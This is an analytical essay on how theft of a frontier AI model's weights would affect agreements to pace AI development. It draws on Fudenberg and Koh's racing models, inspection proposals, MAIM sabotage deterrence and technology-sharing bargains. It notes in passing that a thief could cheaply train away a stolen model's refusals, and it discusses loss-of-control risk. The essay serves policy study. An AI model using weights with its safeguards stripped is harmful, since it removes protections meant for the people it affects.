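In a verified agreement, each side holds back only as long as it can check that the other is holding back too. Because neither has to take the other's word, the agreement might survive the suspicion that follows a theft. In the earlier example, the victim and the thief end up testing for a combined 6.6 weeks, and an agreement to restore their original schedules would bring the total back to 20.

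Each side would keep the agreement only if it expected to lose by cheating. That expectation depends on how dangerous both sides think a race would be and how long cheating could go unnoticed.

### When rivals can hold to a safe speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge also grows steadily, and at any moment it can make models safe up to a certain level of capability, the safety limit. Once the more capable firm passes that limit, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

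The results depend mainly on these quantities:

- g, the safe speed, is how fast the safety limit rises, as a fraction of full development speed. Pacing means developing at speed g.
- α is how fast a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed.
- β is how fast its profits shrink when its rival develops at full speed. It is smaller than α.
- The effective hazard is a single number for the danger of a race. The real hazard may rise as the firms go further past the limit, so Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally costly.

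Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which means about a 59% chance of disaster in one unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, profits grow at half that rate. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 to each firm's growth rate. The hazard is larger than that, so each firm would prefer that both pace.

Now suppose the leading firm believes that its rival will race whatever happens. If it slowed to the safe speed, it would avoid the hazard of 0.9 but lose (1 − g)α = 1 in growth, while its rival would lose nothing. It therefore races as well.

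These two numbers, 0.5 and 1, are the cutoffs in the paper's main result. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing can last. If it is between the cutoffs, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but universal racing cannot, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

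The example falls between the cutoffs, where verification would be most useful. With a discount rate of 3, each firm's expected profit is 0.40 times its current rate of profit if both pace and 0.345 times if both race, which is about 14% less. Neither firm can avoid that loss by slowing down alone. Below the lower cutoff, verification would not help, because firms that see little danger would race even if each could see everything the other did.

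Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and the hazard of 0.9 would exceed both.

### Why a leader may refuse to wait

Two firms that are level and slightly past the safety limit can both pause until safety knowledge catches up. Neither loses ground, and each knows that if it resumed, the other would too. But the models they have already built remain dangerous during the pause, and their profits stop growing. If safety knowledge is far behind, they do better by racing.

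A leader has more to lose by waiting, because the follower keeps going at full speed until it catches up. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with the hazard held constant at 0.9 past the limit. Racing is worth 0.345 in every row.

| Starting position | Value of waiting, then pacing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level, at the safety limit | 0.400 | Wait |
| Level, 0.05 past the limit | 0.354 | Wait |
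| Level, 0.10 past the limit | 0.322 | Race |
| Leader 0.1 ahead, at the limit | 0.370 | Wait |
| Leader 0.1 ahead, 0.05 past the limit | 0.324 | Race |
| Leader 0.4 ahead, at the limit | 0.339 | Race |

Distances are measured by how long a firm would take to cover them at full speed, so a lead of 0.1 is a tenth of a time unit of full-speed work. A leader at the safety limit refuses to wait once its lead exceeds about 0.29.

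A theft could therefore make an agreement possible. A developer with a lead of 0.4 would rather race than let its rival catch up. If a theft cut that lead to 0.1, the developer would have much less to lose by waiting. The paper does not discuss theft, so this is an inference. It holds only if the stolen model is close to the safety limit. If the victim had been relying on its lead for time to make an unfinished model safe, both sides would have a model well past the limit, and the leader might still prefer to race.

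Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms have the same top speed, but the thief probably has fewer chips. If the victim did research 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates, the thief's top speed would be about 0.53. The thief could then hardly exceed the safe speed of 0.5, so the victim would gain almost nothing from the thief's promise to pace. If the two started level, the victim would expect a payoff of 0.41 from racing and 0.40 from an agreement. It would prefer the agreement only if the hazard were above about 0.97, instead of 0.5. The side with more chips may therefore be harder to persuade, although it can slow down with less risk of falling behind.

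### How long cheating can stay hidden

As described earlier, in the version of the model with a deployment lag, L, a firm that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can see the switch and respond. The rival then races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are now at full speed.

If the hazard past the safety limit is a constant λ and the discount rate is r, the value of cheating is

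B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/m,

where k = r − α + βg + λ and m = r − α + β + λ. The first part is what the cheat earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns after its rival starts racing. In the example, k is 2.4 and m is 2.9, so

B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

Keeping the agreement is worth 0.40, and cheating is worth more than that only when the lag, L, is above about 0.61. At that lag, the hidden lead is about 0.3, which keeps the cheat's profits roughly 36% higher than in an even race. The table shows the same calculation for other hazards.

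| Hazard past the safety limit | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The time units are arbitrary and the discount rate is very high, so these lags cannot be converted into months. But they show how much more secrecy an agreement can allow when both sides think a race would be very dangerous. Impatience shortens the lags. If the discount rate rises from 3 to 4, the longest lag for a hazard of 0.9 falls from 0.61 to 0.44. A thief whose copy is losing value each month is likely to be impatient.

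Each side's temptation to cheat on a pacing agreement depends on how long the other would take to notice, so the agreement survives only if both would notice soon enough. The victim would take a very long time to notice cheating in a covert project on stolen weights, because a government that uses the copy only in its own data centres may never release anything that would let the victim judge its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm can help others notice sooner if it cheats by admitting embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff. If only the victim did this, the thief could be sure that the victim was not cheating, but would be as tempted to cheat as before.

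In the version with a lag, the firms sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any detected cheating. If the victim treated the theft as cheating, no agreement could follow. In the version without a lag, the firms look only at their current capabilities, so they can start pacing regardless of what happened before. A victim and a thief would likewise have to set the theft aside and apply the threat only to later violations.

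The model leaves out other features of a theft. It sets a single safety limit for both firms, whereas a thief may have the victim's weights without the victim's safety research. The hazard in the model depends only on the more capable firm, so a second organisation running the same AI adds no danger. The firms choose how fast to develop but not how long to test. They also care only about their own profits, though Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if they cared about the harm to everyone else as well.

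### Trust after a theft

Even a quick check may not be enough if each side doubts that the other would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would both gain by stopping for good. Each thinks its rival either is rational and stops when that is in its interest, or never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. When one firm stops, the other notices only after a random delay.

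The outcome depends on how much trust there is:

- **Low trust.** Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate trust.** Rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- **High trust.** Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival might otherwise race forever. Two rational firms are therefore unlikely to do so.

In the paper's numerical example, the hazard during the race is 1 per unit of time and stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing. Because the gain is so large, the firms need little trust in each other. If each takes half a time unit on average to notice that the other has stopped, the high-trust zone begins where each gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 0.7%. If a theft cut that trust to 5%, disaster would be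 certain.

More impatient firms need more trust. If the discount rate in this example rises from 0.1 to 1, the high-trust zone begins at about 23% even when each firm notices immediately that the other has stopped.

The example also shows when faster detection does the harm mentioned earlier, by giving each firm a reason to wait for the other. Suppose trust is about 8.3%. If each firm takes more than 2.3 time units on average to notice a stop, it loses a lot by waiting for proof, and rational firms can stop together at an agreed moment. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. A firm is willing to stop first only if the average delay is shorter than 0.56 units, because a rational rival will then soon follow.

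After a theft, a moderately good inspection system could therefore be worse than none if trust was already low. However, real developers have more options than the firms in the model. They can stop for a month and start again, so going first is less risky for them.

A theft seems most likely to push the two sides into the low-trust zone. In the numerical example, the intermediate zone disappears when the average delay is less than about 1.1 time units, so a loss of trust would then take the firms straight from the high-trust zone to the low-trust zone. But the victim might lose more trust than it should. A theft shows that a rival will break rules for an advantage, but a rival that pursues its own advantage would also stop when racing became too dangerous. The thief may lose trust as well if it sees the victim lock down its data centres and start a sprint.

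The stolen copy could also weaken both sides' reasons to stop. A victim that expects the thief to cause a disaster anyway has less future profit to protect. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard ends when development ends, but Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a hazard that continues afterwards, as it might if a thief kept using an untested model. A firm then stops only when another month of progress raises its profits by less than λ′/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate, λ is the permanent monthly hazard and λ′ is how much a month of progress adds to that hazard. With r at 1% a month and λ′ at 0.1 percentage points, a firm facing a 2% hazard stops when progress raises its profits by less than 3.3% a month. If the hazard is 9%, the firm continues until progress raises them by less than 1% a month.

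### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement between a victim and a thief would need to cover the chips each side has, the models each trains and how each uses the models it already holds. Inspectors could check much of this without asking where a model came from, so the thief could accept inspection without admitting the theft.

The most detailed draft agreement is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI likely to cause human extinction if development continues as it is. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement,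 and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

The draft limits training by the number of calculations it takes:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

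Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the draft would ban training another model on that scale. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. At half their top speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² calculations and four years to perform 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues list existing methods for finding the chips: supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, satellite images, monitoring of electricity use, inspections at short notice and whistleblowers. The United States and China could each make their own checks without relying on the other's. These methods work best for finding large data centres, so a thief would find it harder to hide the thousands of chips needed to train a new leading model than the few needed to run a stolen one.

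Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The draft would eventually use tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips, which could show whether a chip was training a model or only running one. In 2025 that technology was at an early stage, so inspectors would initially need continuous physical access. Research progress would also gradually weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two after two years to provide the same protection.

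They would therefore restrict some AI research too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and whistleblowers could expose a secret project.

### What a stolen model would do to such an agreement

The draft's main protection is a limit on training, but a thief already has a trained model. The draft would let developers keep running existing models, and a thief could also make small changes to its copy without approval. Training away a model's refusals probably takes far fewer than 10²² calculations.

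Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. They say that once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. The theft of a research model would put the two sides in this position.

The chip limit would still offer some protection. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a model of several terabytes would not fit without compression. A thief would have to run the full model at a monitored site, break the limit or make a smaller version. The smaller version might be good enough for hacking but less useful for research.

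Testing time would be the hardest thing to verify. An inspector would have to confirm that nobody had used the model for real work before the tests were over. A chip that could report whether it was training or running a model would not settle this, because a test and an attack both involve running the model. The chip would report much the same activity whether the model was looking for a flaw in a laboratory copy of a bank's software or in the bank's own system.

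An evaluator inside the organisation could tell the difference, but an intelligence agency would be very reluctant to let one in. The two sides might do better to agree on something easier to observe. For example, each could promise to keep any new model on a cluster of a fixed size, with no outside connections, for the first two months. Inspectors could count the chips and check the cables without reading the model's answers. This would make early hacking and large-scale research harder, but it would not ensure that the tests were any good.

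The victim would also have to let inspectors in soon after a thief had got past its security. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Inspectors from the thief's country might learn how the victim protects its next model, and the victim's government might refuse inspections for that reason. Inspectors from a third country, or equipment that both sides had examined, might be more acceptable, but agreeing on either would take time. If the stolen copy is useful for only seven months, most of the danger could pass before inspections began. An agreement made before a theft would avoid the delay.

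Inspections also can't prevent an open breach. Scher and colleagues worry about how quickly a country could build dangerous AI after abandoning the agreement, since it would still have its chips. A stolen research model could let it move even faster. Their draft agreement relies on diplomatic pressure and sanctions against a country that abandons it and, if those fail, on stronger measures to disrupt that country's AI development.

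### What companies and governments have agreed to

Nobody has agreed to anything close to a verified agreement between victim and thief. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, employees of leading developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. By September the statement had 1,386 signatures.

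The statement warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace development deliberately. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on thezvi's blog, reproduced the text and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

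The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. It therefore commits neither the signers nor their employers to slow down. But it does call for the tools that a victim and a thief would need, and those tools would be much easier to develop before a theft than after.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karpf reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, a blog post published the same day as the essay, Vonk (2026) noted that Anthropic had committed only to the first of the essay's three steps, which was to give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The other two were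 requests to everyone else.

That commitment could shorten Anthropic's deployment lag, but not a foreign thief's. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics of pacing itself, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. The White House Accord does not commit companies to pacing.

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to be on opposite sides of a theft, have agreed to talk. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met.

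*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the U.S. and Chinese governments, confirming that they had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November. Neither commitment limits what either country may build or gives either the right to inspect the other.

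An incident channel could still be useful after a theft. If the stolen model began breaking into other systems, the thief could warn the victim, though the thief might have to describe the model vaguely to avoid admitting where it came from. The victim could also use the channel to ask about a suspected theft before changing its plans. As the earlier example showed, a false belief about a theft can make both sides lose weeks of testing. A denial might not prevent this, since a guilty government would also deny the theft. An offer to let inspectors examine a data centre would be more convincing.

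Agreement on pacing would also require both leaders to believe that a race was dangerous. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone and said the technology must develop under human control. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a leader who believes the hazard is below the lower cutoff would choose to race even with perfect inspections. The two governments might therefore need to discuss the same evidence about the danger before they discuss how to verify an agreement.

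## Threats of sabotage and offers to share technology

Even if the victim and the thief could not agree on inspections, they could still restrain each other. Each could threaten to disrupt the other's AI projects, or offer technology that it would withhold if the other broke a deal. Neither side would have to trust the other's promise of restraint, but each would have to believe that the other would carry out its threat or keep sharing its technology.

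### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone. A rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

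In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states rank their possible responses to a rival's AI project in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. The ranking runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They would not target ordinary commercial services, and they expect the standoff to last only until states can verify each other's projects.

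Their ranking includes the theft of model weights as a form of covert sabotage. Theft narrows the gap between the two sides without damaging the victim's project. A wide gap would make the victim's AI threatening, so a state that can narrow it by stealing has less need to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, similarly suggest that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own industry fell behind.

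### What the threat would do after a theft

The threat of sabotage might discourage the victim from a lockdown and sprint. That combination would alarm the thief, who could no longer see the victim's work or steal the result just as the victim sped up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. If the victim protects its next model from hackers, the thief's remaining options could therefore be more violent.

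The same threat would do less to restrain the thief. The victim's next model needs months of training in large data centres, but the stolen model is already finished. Its several terabytes fit on a few ordinary storage drives, and the thief can keep copies in different places. Sabotage could deprive the thief of chips, but it could not reliably destroy the model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the threat would do more to stop the thief from building a successor than from using the copy.

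A threat of sabotage might even lead the thief to use the stolen copy sooner. Suppose the copy is useful for seven months, and each month there is some chance of an attack that permanently disables the data centres running it. The table uses the same invented risks as before: a 2% monthly chance of disaster with an untested model, and a 1% monthly chance after three months of testing.

| Monthly chance of an attack | Expected months of use without testing | Expected months of use after testing | Cut in cumulative hazard per month of use given up |
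|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 3.3 points |
| 10% | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 points |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 points |

If an attack might end the thief's use of the model anyway, the thief can expect to lose fewer months of use by testing. But the possibility of attack reduces the safety gained from testing by a larger proportion. With a 20% monthly chance of attack, the thief gains about a fifth less safety for each month of use it gives up.

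This calculation assumes that the victim may attack regardless of what the thief does. If the victim threatened to attack only when the thief used an untested copy, the thief would have a reason to test. This would work only if the victim could see how the thief was using the copy and the thief believed that testing would keep its data centres safe. A government that has just lost its best model may struggle to give that assurance convincingly.

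A theft could also make accidents look like attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training results are hard to predict, which helps saboteurs hide their work. A victim whose next training run failed by accident might therefore blame the thief, who has already been inside its systems. The victim would have good grounds to check its models for tampering, but its government might retaliate before the checks were finished.

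### The main criticisms of MAIM

Many critics doubt that a state would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attack on an American AI project could risk nuclear war. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects depend on huge data centres and fragile supply chains, and that most developers have lax security. A successful theft would support their point about security, at least until the victim improved its defences.

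Other critics doubt that states would know when to act, because AI improves in small steps, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a state might sabotage a rival that is stockpiling chips for a harmless national cloud service, or it might miss a new training method and act too late. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. The article adds that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to get ahead, so the monitoring that MAIM requires could itself lead to thefts.

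Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. They also think a vague threat can work. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. That comparison is less helpful for a stolen model, because a thief could use an untested copy in secret for months, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

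A more basic objection concerns what each side stands to lose. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a nuclear power considering a first strike is indifferent when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, V is the value of winning, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike itself. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, an attacker with a 50% chance of success needs V to be 1,020. With a 10% chance, it needs V to be 9,100. A rival that can reliably retaliate therefore makes a first strike very unattractive. The paper argues that an AGI race lacks this protection because the winner would be too powerful for the loser to punish.

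Hendrycks and Khoja had already rejected this kind of comparison. They say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would disrupt the project before it succeeded. Researchers at RAND, whom they quote, objected that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as having its project sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would be slowed down by having to spend time and money on protection. After a theft, however, a victim short of time might take those resources from its safety work.

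Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect their own well enough that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. Neither proposal would stop the victim from speeding up its AI development, but a thief that felt its data centres were safe would have one less reason to do the same.

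### Restraint in return for technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes an exchange based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps share the technology and checks that countries do not use it for weapons.

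In the draft's mathematical model, two states make AI discoveries one at a time. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Each discovery has a small chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both may go back to racing.

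The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

Money often works less well than sharing technology. After a single large payment, the laggard could resume its research. Regular payments can fail too, because the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard stands still, and eventually the leader no longer fears the laggard and stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will not accept the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to make its threat to race again credible.

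The bargain can sometimes hold even if one side cannot monitor the other. Suppose the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard cannot openly use what it discovers, and an accident would expose the research and end the supply of technology from the leader. Cheating may therefore not be worthwhile if transformative AI is far off or accidents are very damaging. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals, and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. This works only under some conditions. Stafford and Trager tested hidden research and hidden discoveries separately, and they accept that real agreements will often need some verification.

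Whether the deal holds also depends on the size of the gap. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Both keep the deal only when the gap is two. This result depends on high stakes. When losing the race does only a quarter as much harm, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap. But if ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind may stop racing even without a deal.

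The treaty's history gives the idea some support. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Several countries that were nearly able to build a bomb insisted on access to civilian technology as a condition of accepting the treaty. But some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes this less likely.

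### How a theft changes the bargain

Stafford and Trager do not discuss theft, but their example suggests that it could either help or prevent a deal. If a theft narrowed the gap from four discoveries to two, the leader would have a new reason to bargain. If it narrowed the gap from two to one, the thief would now prefer to race.

A theft also gives the thief some of the technology that the victim could have offered as a reward. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that rewards usually work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. A stolen copy is a one-time gain that the victim cannot take back if the thief behaves badly, so the victim would have to offer something the thief still lacked, such as access to later models. A thief that expected to steal those models too would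 have no reason to behave well in exchange for them, so the victim would first have to improve its security.

The victim's government might refuse to reward a theft, especially if doing so would encourage others to steal. Mueller warns that sharing technology can reduce a rival's suspicion but increase its ability to attack. A government that stole a model for fear of being dominated is also unlikely to accept Stafford and Trager's bargain, which leaves the leader as the only state working towards transformative AI. It might agree to a smaller deal, such as keeping the copy out of AI research for six months in return for the victim's test results.

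In the draft's model, the leader shares only technology it has already tested, along with its knowledge of how to use that technology safely. A thief gets the AI without most of that knowledge, so the victim could still offer the missing knowledge to make the stolen AI safer.

### Sharing only safety methods

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO forces. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, explained the idea behind the locks, but not their designs, in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones.

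After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials debated whether to share nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan. David Sanger and William Broad (2007) reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* that the government decided against it. Sharing the locks could have revealed too much about American weapons and raised legal problems. Pakistani officials feared that the Americans would hide a way to disable Pakistan's weapons. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on training and equipment, such as helicopters and nuclear detectors, to help Pakistan guard its arsenal.

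Another objection to sharing such locks is that a government that trusts them may feel safer keeping its weapons assembled and ready to use. AI safety methods could have the same effect. Suppose the victim gives the thief its list of known faults and their fixes, so that the thief can achieve in one month what would otherwise take three months of testing. The results below assume the same seven-month window and the same invented risks.

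| What the thief does | Months of use | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Skips testing | 7 | 13% |
| Tests for three months without help | 4 | 4% |
| Tests for one month with the victim's help | 6 | 6% |

If the thief would have skipped testing, sharing technology cuts the risk by more than half. Sharing raises the risk if the thief would have tested for three months anyway, because it can then deploy earlier. On these figures, sharing reduces the expected risk if the chance that the thief would skip its tests is more than about one in five. The pressures on the thief make skipping them quite likely, so the case for sharing seems fairly strong.

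The figures cover only accidents. Better safety methods could also make the stolen model more reliable at the hacking or surveillance the thief wants it for. Sharing a list of the model's faults could be dangerous too, because the victim's customers may be using the same model, and the thief could exploit any fault the victim had not yet fixed. The victim would do better to share test methods and ways of detecting a model that deceives its users, and to hold back its methods for making models more capable. Safety methods and capability methods can be hard to separate, because a model that follows instructions better is also more useful.

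The thief might suspect a trap, as Pakistan did, particularly if the victim sent it software. Published safety methods would be easier to trust, because the thief could implement them itself and outsiders could check them for mistakes. The thief could also use them without admitting that it had the model. As with McNaughton's speech, the victim would get no promise in return, but it could publish them at once.

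### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

The United States and China once tried to limit theft itself. On September 25, 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. The pledge did not ban spying for national security or provide for inspections.

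Chinese intrusions did fall. In *Red Line Drawn*, the security company FireEye (2016) studied 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China. The number of networks these groups broke into fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016.

The pledge cannot explain all of the decline, which began more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the American government. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and it threatened sanctions in the weeks before the 2015 summit. Some of the apparent decline may also have come from a shift to fewer but more skilful intrusions, which investigators were less likely to find.

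The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was clearly violating the agreement. A month later the United States charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to hack technology companies and their suppliers around the world. China denied the accusations.

The episode suggests that a threat of sanctions and a pledge can reduce theft for a while, even without inspections. But a similar pledge would protect AI models poorly. The same weights can serve a company and an army, so a government could say that it took them for national security, which the 2015 terms allowed. A large drop in intrusions would also be less reassuring, because one successful intrusion is enough to copy a leading model.
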